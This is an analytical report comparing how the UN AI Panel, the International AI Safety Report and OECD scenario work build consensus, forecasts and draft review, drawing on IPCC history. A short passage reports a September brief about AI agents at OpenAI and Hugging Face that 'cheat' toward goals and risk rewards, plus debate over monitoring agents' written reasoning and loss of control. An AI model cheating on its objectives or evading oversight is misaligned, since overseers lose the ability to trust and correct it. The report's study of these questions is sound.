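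A structured survey, in which many experts answer the same questions separately, can reveal why they disagree. The survey behind the 1.2% figure covered economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and people with strong forecasting records, and included forecasts for different scenarios of AI progress. The Panel reports that the vast majority of the disagreement remained even when the experts all assumed the same progress. It concludes that they disagree mainly about how labour markets will absorb AI, rather than how capable AI will become.

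The survey is evidence against the explanation Bengio gave reporters at the launch of the same report, that economists typically reach different conclusions because they have different mental pictures of where AI is going. A finance ministry that accepted this explanation would spend its money on tracking AI capabilities when it could learn more by studying how firms hire.

Reducing a survey to its median hides how much the experts disagree. If half of them put the chance of an event at 10% and the other half at 90%, the median is 50%, an estimate that none of them gave. Showing the full distribution of answers is more accurate but takes longer to explain, and the result still depends on whom the organisers invited and who replied.

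In a paper written before the UN Panel existed, Bommasani argues that the AI Safety Report is good at gathering evidence but that no institution exists to help researchers form a consensus. Bommasani, who is also in the writing group of the 2026 Report, wants a much larger group to work on this, and suggests NeurIPS, the leading annual conference on AI research, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. NeurIPS could test the idea with a year-round working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers' views before and after the conference.

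The suggested topics are sensibly narrow. They include which tests of AI models are trustworthy and how lawmakers should decide which models a rule covers. Lawmakers have often based that decision on the amount of computing power used to train a model. Bommasani answers the objection that AI researchers are too divided by arguing that people who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on how to measure it.

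Seeking expert consensus through NeurIPS would suit technical questions better than most of what the UN Panel covers. A conference of machine-learning researchers has no special authority on wages or child development, and Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding. A third source of expert consensus could also confuse policymakers if it differed from the other two. Bommasani concedes that parallel efforts can fragment a consensus, which is a reason to give the NeurIPS results to the existing assessors instead of issuing them as a competing assessment.

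Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that authors each write down their assessment of a finding before the group discusses it, so that the first or loudest speaker does not set the answer. As a smaller step that need not wait for a conference, the UN Panel's 40 members could do this by secret ballot for their ten or so main findings and publish the counts, for example 31 with high confidence, seven with medium and two with low. Members employed by companies or states would not have to reveal how they voted. The Panel would need to show specialists' answers separately where there are enough specialists to stay anonymous, because a journalist's view on biological weapons should not count for as much as a biologist's.

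## How scenarios and forecasts are built and used

A ballot on the UN Panel's main findings would suit claims about present-day AI. But governments also want to know what AI will be able to do in 2030, and assessors usually answer with a few scenarios without probabilities. IPCC reports have included scenarios since 1990, and climate researchers have argued for much of the time since about how people misread them.

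### Making a scenario set

Authors start by choosing drivers, the factors that could change how the future turns out. The drivers in the UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* include how widely people adopt AI, whether it replaces workers or helps them, and how far countries cooperate. Authors then set assumptions for each driver, but combining these quickly produces too many futures. Five drivers with three possible assumptions each can combine in 243 ways.

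The next step is to work out what a combination would lead to, by writing a narrative, running a model or both. Climate researchers use integrated assessment models, which calculate emissions from assumptions about population, economic growth and the cost of technologies. Many of these models calculate the cheapest way to meet a given energy demand within an emissions limit. Finally, the authors choose a few cases to publish. UK officials chose five, grouped by whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates.

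Assessments rely on judgement throughout, but it is hardest to notice in the models. In most of the scenarios that keep warming below 2°C, for example, countries burn huge quantities of plants for energy and bury the carbon. Nobody does this on anything like the necessary scale. The method appears so often partly because the models minimise cost and give less weight to costs that fall decades from now. Few modellers have explored a world without economic growth. A minister who saw ten such scenarios could easily conclude that there was no alternative to burying carbon, when the scenarios agreed because the modellers had built their models in similar ways.

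### The IPCC's scenario families

| Set | Developed | Cases | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA90 | 1988–1990 | 4 | First emissions scenarios for climate models |
| IS92 | 1991–1994 | 6 | Covered the full range of greenhouse gases |
| SRES (Special Report on Emissions Scenarios) | 1996–2000 | 40, with 6 highlighted | Storylines, several models and an open call to researchers |
| RCPs (Representative Concentration Pathways) | 2005–2010 | 4 | Researchers outside the IPCC took over |
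| SSPs (Shared Socioeconomic Pathways) | 2010–2016 | 5 storylines | Separated social trends from climate policy |

SRES built its storylines around two questions: whether the world would become more global or more regional, and whether people would put the economy or the environment first. That gave four storylines, which teams using six models turned into 40 scenarios. At the IPCC's request, none of the scenarios included new climate policies.

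In 2006 the IPCC stopped making scenarios itself and asked researchers to make them, though it still sponsored many of their meetings. The researchers picked four scenarios from the literature and named each after its radiative forcing in watts per square metre, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences would be trapping by 2100. The lowest, RCP2.6, was popular with climate negotiators because it fitted their 2°C goal, and the researchers checked that it was scientifically sound before accepting it.

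Each RCP came from a different model with its own assumptions about population and growth, so the difference between two RCPs does not measure the effect of a climate policy. The SSPs dealt with this by describing five societies without any climate policy. Modellers can add a policy, such as a carbon price, to each society and see how far emissions fall.

Shared scenarios are useful even if none of them comes true, because they make separate studies easier to compare and combine. For example, a crop scientist in India and a flood engineer in the Netherlands can compare their results if both assumed the same future emissions.

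### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 had the highest emissions of the four and was the only one designed without climate policy. Researchers comparing action with inaction therefore tended to use it to represent inaction, and many called it "business as usual". But it was designed to sit near the top of the no-policy scenarios in the literature, so a typical world without climate policy would have had lower emissions.

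The same thing had happened earlier with the 1992 set of scenarios. Researchers often used a high-emissions case, IS92a, as their baseline, although the IPCC had recommended in writing that they use the full range.

In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that RCP8.5 was a misleading guide to where the world was heading, because it would require a roughly fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. In 2021 Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie similarly called the scenario's assumptions about coal implausible and out of date.

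Scenario developers replied that no single scenario is "business as usual", because many futures are possible without new climate policies and nobody should treat one as more likely than the rest. IPCC authors acknowledged the dispute in their 2021 report but kept using the very high case because they could not rule out its greenhouse gas concentrations. Warming might, for instance, release more carbon from soils than models predict. Climate modellers also find an extreme case convenient because it makes the effects of warming easier to distinguish from ordinary variation in the weather.

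Those are good reasons to run RCP8.5 through a climate model, but they don't justify telling a city that it shows what will happen if governments do nothing. The developers' first reply was also less helpful than it sounds, because a planner told that no scenario is more likely than another still has to choose one. In 2026 the developers dropped the old highest-emissions scenario from their new set. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the set, called such high emissions implausible given cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions.

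Pielke writes in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee* that a small circle of people makes these scenarios. The new set has 64 authors and dataset creators, 21 of whom had also co-authored at least one of the papers that founded the RCPs and SSPs. Of the 29 dataset creators, 16 work at one of two institutes, one in Austria and the other in Germany. Pielke could find no published rules on how the project selects its experts, handles conflicts of interest or decides which scenarios to include. He stresses that he is not alleging wrongdoing.

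The overlap in authors is weak evidence of a problem. Perhaps 200 people in the world do this work, so some overlap is to be expected, and two-thirds of the 64 were new. The concentration in two institutes and the lack of published rules are more worrying, especially as related scenarios help central banks test whether commercial banks could withstand climate change. The project publishes the names of its steering committee and advisory group, as Pielke's own footnotes mention, but the lists don't explain how members were chosen.

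A wider group might well have changed some assumptions, though none of this shows that it would have dropped RCP8.5 sooner. Pielke cites a study by Tejal Kanitkar and colleagues in India of 556 scenarios from the last IPCC assessment. In every scenario, average income in regions with 60% of the world's people was still below the global average in 2050. Of the 36 institutions behind the new set of scenarios, one is in China, two are in India and two are in Africa.

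### Should scenarios have probabilities?

In 2001 the IPCC projected that the world would warm by 1.4–5.8°C by 2100, depending on the SRES emissions scenario and the climate model, but did not estimate how likely different outcomes within that range were. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* that policymakers needed to know how likely the high end was. A government would prepare differently for a one-in-ten chance of 5.8°C than for a one-in-a-thousand chance. Schneider also argued that if the experts did not estimate the odds, readers with less knowledge would.

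Under the simplest assumption, that every scenario is equally probable, the estimated chance of an outcome depends on how many scenarios the authors happened to publish. If two out of six scenarios exceed a dangerous level of warming, the estimate is 33%. If the authors then add two more high scenarios to explore some detail of coal use, it rises to four out of eight, or 50%, though nothing about the world has changed.

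Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the SRES scenarios, replied that natural scientists can often base probabilities on repeated measurements, but that nobody can do this for a century of human choices. Those choices also affect one another, so researchers cannot estimate the probability of each one separately and multiply the results. Grübler and Nakicenovic feared that assigning probabilities to scenarios would present made-up expert opinion as knowledge and hide how uncertain the future was.

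The history of RCP8.5 supports Schneider. Its developers gave it no probability, and many readers treated it as the expected outcome. But Grübler and Nakicenovic had a good point about choices, because a probability that depends on what readers decide is not much use to them in deciding. If a report told governments there was an 80% chance of high emissions, and they responded by cutting emissions, it would be hard to say whether the 80% had been wrong.

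It seems best to assume a particular set of policies and estimate how probable each outcome is under them. For example, experts could estimate how probable a given level of emissions is if governments add no new climate policies, and if they keep their current promises. This should be easier for AI in 2030 than for emissions in 2100, because the period is much shorter and governments have little control over some of the main uncertainties, such as whether training models with more computing power will keep improving them.

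### The OECD's scenarios to 2030

The main AI scenarios come without probabilities. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four broad possibilities in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper. They reviewed research, extended past trends, interviewed nine experts and revised the scenarios after comments from a larger OECD expert group. Their evidence runs to October 2025.

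| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take a person hours, with frequent errors | Give detailed prompts and check the work |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take hours or days | Define tasks and review important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer-based tasks that take up to a month | Set general directions and limits |
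| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | Collaborate where necessary |

Hobbs and colleagues also score each scenario on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. If progress accelerates, AI reaches 5 on seven of them and 4 on the two physical ones. The researchers give evidence for and against each scenario. Against acceleration, for example, they cite a randomised trial in which AI assistants did not make expert programmers more productive, and the possibility that developers will run short of energy or computing power for experiments. This evidence is more useful to a government than the scores, because officials can watch for it themselves.

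The OECD's first scenario, in which AI levels off at about its 2025 abilities, has already proved wrong. In 2025 the best systems could solve some 20% of the problems on the FrontierMath test, and in July 2026 the UN Panel put the best score at 88%. Progress could still stall later, but at a higher level, so a government that planned around this scenario would be preparing for AI systems much weaker than those already in use.

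Hobbs and colleagues say they assign no probabilities because the future of AI is too uncertain. But they report that when the experts were asked what they expected in 2030, they described abilities that fitted the two middle scenarios. That is a rough forecast, even though every expert thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. It appears near the end of the paper but not in the executive summary, where they say only that the evidence can't rule out any of the four scenarios.

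The 2026 AI Safety Report draws on this OECD work, but the two are less independent than they look. Seven of the nine people interviewed for the OECD work were the AI Safety Report's chair, Bengio, or its senior advisers, and an eighth worked at the UK institute that houses its secretariat. The OECD team also thanks the AI Safety Report's writers for their input. Much of this overlap is probably unavoidable, since both groups wanted well-known experts on advanced AI. But similar scenarios in the two documents mostly reflect the views of the same people.

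In their summary, Bengio and colleagues merge the OECD's first two scenarios, leaving three. They add that current trends are consistent with continued improvement. This slightly favours the middle scenario, but a finance minister can't tell from it whether dramatic acceleration has a 2% or a 30% chance.

### What "if this rate continues" means

In July 2026 the UN Panel used a conditional statement instead of a set of scenarios. It said that if the trend in one study continues, with the length of certain software tasks agents can complete doubling every four to seven months, agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. Over two years, task length would grow 64-fold if it doubled every four months and about 11-fold if it doubled every seven.

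The Panel's own chart has more precise figures. Task length doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months after that. Over two years, those rates give growth of about 12-fold and 37-fold. Rounding the doubling times to "four to seven months" makes the fastest case look much faster than the one in the chart. It also suggests uncertainty about a single rate, when the chart shows an older rate and a newer one. If "this rate" means the current one, the projection is about 37-fold.

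The same arithmetic can put dates on "soon". If agents could manage eight-hour tasks in July 2026, then at the Panel's two rounded rates they would manage 40-hour tasks (a working week) after about nine to 16 months, and 160-hour tasks (a working month) after about 17 to 30 months. They would therefore manage month-long software tasks between the end of 2027 and early 2029, whereas the OECD's scenario of continued progress describes such abilities in 2030. This difference could arise because the OECD considers a wider range of professional work, but readers of the two documents would have to infer that themselves.

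The projection also depends on how often an agent must succeed. METR usually measures the length of task that agents complete half the time. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could "reliably" complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Months earlier, according to the first Key Update, agents were already succeeding half the time on tasks of over two hours. An employer replacing a programmer would care more about the half-hour figure, but a government worried about hackers might care more about the two-hour figure, because hackers can try again after a failure.

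News reports tend to drop qualifications. On the day the Panel published its report, The Express Tribune ran a Reuters story, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), with the subheading "AI task complexity is doubling every four to seven months". The subheading left out that the finding came from a single study and applied only to certain software tasks. The newspaper wasn't entirely to blame for the word "complexity", because the Panel's own chart caption also says that METR measures the "complexity" of tasks. A task can be long without being complex, as when someone renames thousands of files by hand.

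*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a paper on whether AI erodes shared knowledge, recommends conditional forecasts partly because nobody can honestly reduce them to a slogan. The newspaper's subheading suggests that this reason is too hopeful. But the paper makes a good case that, until researchers can estimate the probabilities, forecasts should state where outcomes could diverge and what would decide between them.

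Elsewhere in its report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in effect forecasts where AI will end up, without giving conditions, dates or probabilities. It lists possible short-, medium- and long-term trajectories but doesn't say how many years each term covers. The medium term includes networks of AI agents and "established governance frameworks", and the long term includes self-improving agents and exponential acceleration. Under the heading "main takeaway", the Panel then says that the field is advancing towards these developments and, "ultimately, self-improving systems". The list includes shortages of energy and data, but no trajectory in which they stop progress.

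The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was more careful in its September brief on the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, where it separated what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do later. The Panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it warned readers not to take that uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

### A survey with probabilities

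Researchers can ask experts to put numbers on AI scenarios. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked people how probable each one was, then what would happen to the US economy if it came true. The UN Panel's median productivity forecast comes from this survey.

In the slow scenario, AI can handle half the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, writes books good enough to win prizes, and helps in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Respondents were to judge what AI could do, even if firms had not adopted it.

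Economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability on average, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave the rapid scenario 13%. Individual answers varied widely. Among people who worked in AI companies or AI policy, the middle half of the answers for the slow scenario ranged from about 17% to 60%.

| Economists' median forecast | All things considered | If AI progress is rapid |
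|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2030 | 61.0% | 59.3% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 58.3% | 55.0% |

The left-hand column looks almost like business as usual, and a ministry that saw only those numbers might decide it had nothing to prepare for. The numbers look that way partly because the rapid scenario has a low probability. A 14% chance that growth will be 0.8 percentage points higher raises the average by only about 0.1 points. The economists also expected firms to adopt AI slowly, as they did electricity. Karger and colleagues estimate that, by 2050, the US labour force would have around ten million fewer people under rapid progress than under slow progress. They caution that the two scenarios would probably differ in other ways too.

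The UN Panel's median of 1.2% a year covers all growth in total factor productivity, which is what Karger and colleagues asked about in the survey. That growth was already averaging about 1% a year, so the economists expected an increase closer to 0.2 percentage points than to 1.2.

These numbers should be read with caution. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI professionals and got usable answers from 121, or about one in 40. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Reweighting the answers for experience and region made little difference overall, but it can't correct for any difference in views between people who were willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI and people who weren't. The survey also closed in February 2026, before much of that year's progress,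 so the same people might now give the rapid scenario more than 14%.

Even with those weaknesses, the survey gives a government more information than the OECD's scenarios do. Readers can disagree with the 14% figure, and researchers can repeat the survey next year to see whether it has changed. The full spread of answers also shows the uncertainty that led the OECD to leave out probabilities.

### When a scenario hides a forecast

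Scenarios are most useful for testing a plan. A labour ministry can ask whether its retraining scheme would cope if AI took over month-long office tasks by 2030, and the answer is useful even if the chance of that happening is only one in ten. Scenarios also suit questions that depend mainly on what governments decide. They are a poor substitute for forecasts when officials must choose how to divide spending between dangers, because that choice depends on how likely each danger is.

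A set of scenarios contains an implicit forecast whenever its presentation makes one case look like the expected one, for example by calling it the baseline or putting it in the middle of three. Authors may not intend this, but many readers will assume that the extremes are there for completeness.

AI assessors could prevent much of this with a few rules. Anyone who calls a scenario a baseline should have to state which policies it assumes and roughly how probable it is under them. If the consulted experts lean towards some of the cases, the summary should report this and give the number of experts. Every conditional statement should have a quantity, a date and, for AI agents, a success rate, which would also let others score it later. Instead of "soon", for instance, the UN Panel could have written that the length of software task that agents complete half the time will grow about 37-fold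 by July 2028 if it keeps doubling every 4.6 months, or about 12-fold if it doubles every 6.6 months, the older rate. This wording is longer, but a newspaper could print it without losing the condition.

Scenario sets should also have an expiry date. RCP8.5 stayed in use for about six years after Hausfather and Peters criticised it in *Nature*, partly because thousands of studies already depended on it. AI scenarios don't yet have that much research depending on them, so they are easy to replace. Yearly reviewers would have caught the OECD's stalled scenario by October 2026 and could have restarted it from the abilities AI had by then.

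Authors should publish how they chose the drivers and the experts, and include people from outside the usual group. For its next set of scenarios, the OECD could interview nine people, no more than two or three of whom work on the AI Safety Report. This would take almost no extra effort, and any agreement between the two documents would then be stronger evidence.

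## Expert review of drafts

In expert review, people who did not write a draft read it before publication and tell the authors what is wrong with it. An outside reader could have caught several slips in the UN Panel's preliminary report, including a wrong year in the summary and an annual growth rate set beside a ten-year total. Authors still decide what to change, so the results depend heavily on whether anyone requires them to respond to reviewers' comments.

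### The IPCC's review rounds

According to Livingston, IPCC authors write two full drafts of each report, and governments then comment on the summary in a final round. Anyone can register as an expert reviewer by describing their own expertise, so the authors don't choose who reviews their drafts.

The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change drew 78,007 comments, by the IPCC's count.

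| Round | Reviewers | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, April–June 2019 | 750 experts | 23,462 |
| Second draft, March–June 2020 | 1,279 experts, plus governments | 51,387 |
| Final draft, May–June 2021 | Governments | 3,158 |

Reviewers submitted an average of about 330 comments for each of the 234 authors. Many concern spelling or a missing reference. In a few, a reviewer says that a paragraph misstates the evidence, and a tired author can easily overlook one of these comments.

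Each chapter of an IPCC report has review editors, who are experienced researchers from outside its writing team. They check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment, advise them on disputes and make sure the text mentions real controversies. They cannot rewrite the chapter themselves. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

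The IPCC made its procedures this formal after a dispute over its 1995 report. Some American scientists accused IPCC authors of evading review and falsifying results for political reasons. Because the charge was about procedure, the authors could not answer it with evidence about the climate. In 1999 the IPCC began rewriting its rules in more legal terms, according to *Learning*, Beck and Siebenhüner's chapter on how the organisation has changed. They think this made the IPCC better able to withstand political attacks but less flexible.

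### How the glacier claim passed review

The IPCC already had two review rounds and review editors in 2007, when it published the claim, in a chapter on Asia, that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. The chapter cited a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 article in *New Scientist*. That article relied on the comments of one Indian glaciologist.

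According to the same paragraph, the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. Those areas match a 1996 estimate for all glaciers outside the polar regions, but that estimate was for 2350.

Reviewers came close to catching the mistake in the second draft. One asked how vanished glaciers could still cover 100,000 square kilometres, and the authors noted that they had failed to clarify this. Another mentioned research showing that some large Karakoram glaciers were growing, and the authors replied that they could not obtain it. Japan's government asked how certain the claim was, and the authors answered that they had made appropriate revisions. The review editors did not step in, and the date stayed in the report.

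A specialist would have known at once that so much ice could not melt in under 30 years. But many of the IPCC's glacier experts were working on the separate volume on physical science. The IPCC withdrew the claim in January 2010, almost three years after publishing it.

More reviewers, particularly glaciologists, might have helped, but the authors already had enough warning to recheck their source. Their replies closed each comment without dealing with it. An AI panel could make the same mistake if it copied the IPCC's review rounds without requiring someone to judge the replies.

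### The InterAcademy Council's inquiry

In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an alliance of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. The Council reported that August. According to Beck and Siebenhüner, it rejected the accusation that authors had deliberately manipulated the science, but found too little openness about how the IPCC chose authors, reviewers and evidence. It also concluded that the IPCC's management could no longer cope with the size of the task.

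The Council wanted review editors to fully use the authority they already had. To keep important comments from getting lost, it proposed that the editors list the most significant issues soon after each review round. Authors would answer those in detail, reply briefly to other substantive comments, and not write replies to editorial ones. The Council also wanted stricter rules on sources not published in journals.

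The IPCC adopted many of the Council's recommendations in 2010 and 2011. It set up a procedure for correcting errors, agreed a conflict-of-interest policy and told authors that newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information. It also created an executive committee to act between plenaries. The Council had recommended including some outsiders, but the IPCC filled the committee with its own office-holders. Authors still reply to review comments one by one.

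Beck and Siebenhüner call the resulting reforms a "lowest common denominator". All the governments in the plenary had to agree to the reforms, which mainly made procedures clearer to the scientists and officials already taking part. The criticism seems a little harsh on the review process, since any qualified person can join it and anyone can read the comments afterwards. However, Beck and Siebenhüner have a point about the Council's broader advice. The Council called for fundamental changes to the IPCC's management, but the IPCC adjusted individual procedures instead.

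### Who reviews the AI Safety Report

The AI Safety Report has many reviewers for a document published about once a year. Bengio and colleagues sent the combined draft of the 2026 edition to the Expert Advisory Panel, 24 senior advisers, 18 companies and 30 civil-society and research organisations. They thank another 71 people as informal reviewers, including the economist David Autor and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner.

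Members of the Expert Advisory Panel gave "technical feedback only". A government's nominee could therefore say that a figure was wrong or a study was missing, but was not supposed to object that a finding was politically unwelcome. Outsiders can't check whether members kept to this limit, because the process that Bengio and colleagues describe does not include publishing comments or replies. No review editor checks which comments the writers adopt, either.

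Publication matters most for the comments from companies. The 18 reviewers from industry include people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which make the kind of AI that the report assesses. These companies are worth asking because they can correct mistakes about their own models that nobody else would notice. But the writers might also soften a sentence about a failed safety test after a company objects to it. A published reply would show readers whether the company had supplied a missing fact or just complained.

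Five of the 30 civil-society and research organisations that reviewed the report, including SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also employ someone who helped to write it. This is a minor weakness, because the field is small and a colleague can be a tough critic, but the 30 organisations provide less outside scrutiny than 30 independent ones would.

In the foreword, Bengio calls the report the most rigorous assessment of AI capabilities, risks and risk management available. That may well be true, since few other documents on AI are reviewed by so many experts. Publishing the reviewers' comments would let readers judge the claim for themselves.

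### How the UN Panel checked its first report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its preliminary report in about three months and left wider consultation for later. The Panel describes only its own meetings in its account of the process. It thanks donors and staff but names no outside reviewers.

Forty people from many disciplines can catch many of one another's mistakes, but they all had the same tight deadline. At least 17 works appear more than once among the 386 entries in the reference list, so the Panel used fewer than 386 sources. In the part on African languages, two consecutive entries have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one entry must be wrong, which a reader would have noticed by clicking the links.

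The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no obligation to improve its review of drafts next time. It says in its FAQ that it may consult outside experts "informally", which permits outside review but doesn't entitle reviewers to a response. The Panel had not published any rules of procedure by early December 2026. Oweke writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that the Panel's scientific credibility will depend on, among other things, rigorous methods for reviewing drafts.

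The EU's scientific panel on AI has less freedom than the UN Panel to set its own rules. *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025), part of the European Commission's regulation on the EU panel, requires the panel's experts to adopt rules by majority vote, with the secretariat's agreement, and to review them at least every two years. Requiring the secretariat's agreement would be a drawback at the UN, where governments wanted to keep the secretariat out of such decisions. But the UN Panel could copy the two-year review without giving its secretariat a veto.

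Thematic briefs get less scrutiny than annual reports, according to Oweke. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its September brief labelled "unedited". That label usually refers to the UN's own editing, so it does not show whether any outside expert had read the brief.

A reviewer might have improved the brief's wording. Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel attributed human motives to AI agents, for example by writing that the agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to benefit other agents. The Panel had explained that it used words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour, but this doesn't easily cover "willingly". The Panel could have reworded the sentence in a few minutes.

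Tucker and colleagues make a broader objection, which would have taken longer to settle. They argue that an agent's written reasoning reflects only what is plausible given its training data and the text it receives. Other researchers, including Bengio, see reading this reasoning as a promising but fragile way to monitor AI systems. A review editor could have asked the Panel to mention this disagreement, since it affects how much anyone can conclude from the agents' notes.

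### Reforms that would suit AI reports

The easiest reform would be to open drafts to public comment. The UN Panel could start now with its preliminary report, which is public and which it has promised to update during the year, and publish the comments with its replies. Open calls tend to attract people who have time and already follow the subject, so the Panel should also invite particular people who might not otherwise hear about the consultation, such as a nurse who speaks Tigrinya.

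Anyone can now use a chatbot to write a thousand plausible objections in an afternoon, so a company or government that wanted to delay a report could submit more than its authors can readily answer during an open comment period. The Panel could require reviewers to register under their own names, point to a specific passage and give a source for any factual correction. It could also group repeated comments and answer each group once.

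Publishing replies takes time, but sorting the comments, as the InterAcademy Council suggested, would save much of it. If the Panel got 4,000 comments and spent ten minutes on each, answering them all would take almost 17 hours per member. If 300 of them needed half an hour, 1,700 needed five minutes and the rest were editorial, the total would fall to a little over seven hours per member. Some reviewers would be less frank in public, especially about their employers. The Panel could let reviewers withhold their names from publication if they have a good reason, as long as it still publishes the comment and the type of organisation they work for.

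Review editors would need more independence and authority than they had in the glacier case. Five or six might be enough for the UN Panel, and national science academies could nominate them so that the co-chairs would not choose their own critics. The editors should not control the text, but if the members dismissed a major comment without properly considering it, the editors could say so in a short published note. Most authors would work hard to avoid such a note.

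While governments were negotiating the Panel's design, *Submission to the United Nations* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025) made a similar proposal, for a separate Scientific Advisory Board to provide oversight and peer review. It did not explain who would appoint the board or what would happen if the Panel ignored it. It also proposed that the Panel produce seven kinds of output, including quarterly reports on best practice, which would leave part-time experts little time to answer reviewers.

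Paid checkers could do the tedious work that volunteers tend to skip. In the ERROR project, researchers at the University of Bern pay reviewers to look for mistakes in published papers, with a bonus for finding serious ones. An AI panel would mainly need people to compare each number and reference with its source. At 15 minutes each, checking all 386 references in the preliminary report would take one person about 97 hours, or less than three weeks of work.

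Using two checkers who work separately would also give a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds ten, and six are the same. The second checker has then found half of the first one's errors. If the second checker also found half of all the errors in the report, there are about 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because both are likely to miss the subtlest mistakes. Paying per error would also reward trivial finds, so most of the fee should be a fixed amount.

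An outside audit examines the whole organisation, including how it picks authors and whether it follows its own rules. The InterAcademy Council reviewed the IPCC only after errors had caused public embarrassment and opponents of climate policy were already using them against it. IPBES planned an external review as part of its first work programme and received the results in 2019. An organisation is probably more willing to admit problems in a planned audit than when it is under attack.

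An audit of the UN Panel should be finished before September 2027, when the General Assembly opens the session in which it can decide on the Panel's future. The Council needed about five months to review a much larger organisation, so auditors who started in April could report in time. Governments that dislike the Panel might quote the audit's criticisms selectively. But without an audit, governments would have to rely mostly on the Panel's own account and what its critics had published.

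### A calendar for an annual report

IPCC review would be far too slow for AI. The 2021 physical-science report was published more than two years after its first draft, partly because of the pandemic. At the more recent rate in the UN Panel's chart, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every 4.6 months. If that rate continued, the length would grow nearly 60-fold over the same period.

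An annual report could go through two shorter rounds in 16 weeks.

| Weeks before publication | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 to 13 | Invited experts comment on the first draft |
| 13 to 11 | Members revise it and add new evidence |
| 11 to 8 | Registered reviewers and governments comment on the second draft |
| 8 to 5 | Members reply, and review editors check the replies to major comments |
| 5 to 4 | Paid checkers go through numbers and references |
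| 4 to 0 | Staff translate and lay out the report |

Outside reviewers would see only evidence that was in the second draft, 11 weeks before publication. Suppose AI agents could manage eight-hour tasks then. If the length of task they could manage kept doubling every 4.6 months, it would reach nearly 12 hours by publication, and the printed figure would be about a third too low. A figure only a month old at publication, as the newest sources in the preliminary report were, would be about 14% too low.

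That is acceptable for most of the report, because findings about who controls AI or how schools use it change little in 11 weeks. For the few figures that change quickly, the Panel could allow updates until two weeks before publication, provided that a checker confirms each one and the text gives its date. The eight-hour figure would then be only about 7% too low. Members could not add new conclusions during this period, because no reviewer would have seen them.

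The Panel would need a complete first draft by 9 January to publish its next annual report on 1 May 2027, in time for that month's UN meeting in New York. That is probably too soon if the Panel has not started the draft. It could instead treat the preliminary report as the first draft, collect comments over the winter and have the second draft ready by 13 February.

A thematic brief needs a much shorter review, perhaps two weeks with ten outside readers. Tucker and colleagues published their criticism of the September brief 15 days after it came out, so experts can respond in about that time. The extra two weeks would have made the brief miss the gathering of world leaders in New York unless the Panel had finished its draft by early September. The brief might then have received less attention, but the incident it described had already ended in July.

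## Government approval of the text

Expert reviewers can ask for changes to a report but cannot require them. Governments have more power over an IPCC Summary for Policymakers, because the IPCC cannot publish it until the delegations present have agreed on every sentence. No government has that power over either AI report.

### A week in plenary

The IPCC (2024) distinguishes three levels of endorsement. Governments "approve" a Summary for Policymakers line by line. They "adopt" the Synthesis Report, which combines the work of the three working groups, section by section. They "accept" the long underlying chapters, agreeing that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, but they do not debate its wording.

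An approval session usually takes about a week. Roughly 120 of the IPCC's 195 member governments attend its plenaries and around 40 take an active part, according to *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025), a paper for the designers of a similar panel on drug-resistant infections. Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia are among the most active. Some delegates from poorer countries rely on an IPCC travel fund and may have to leave if the session overruns. Preparation is also uneven because governments often receive the final draft only a day or even an hour before the session opens, according to *Politics of approval*.

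Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing the authors and the scientists who lead the working group. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* lists the kinds of objection they make: that a sentence is unclear, inaccurate, unbalanced, irrelevant to policy, too prescriptive or inconsistent with procedure. A government worried about its coal exports would not get a sentence changed by saying so, but it can object that the sentence unfairly singles out one fuel. De Pryck thinks that most comments make the text clearer and that some give the authors a useful reality check.

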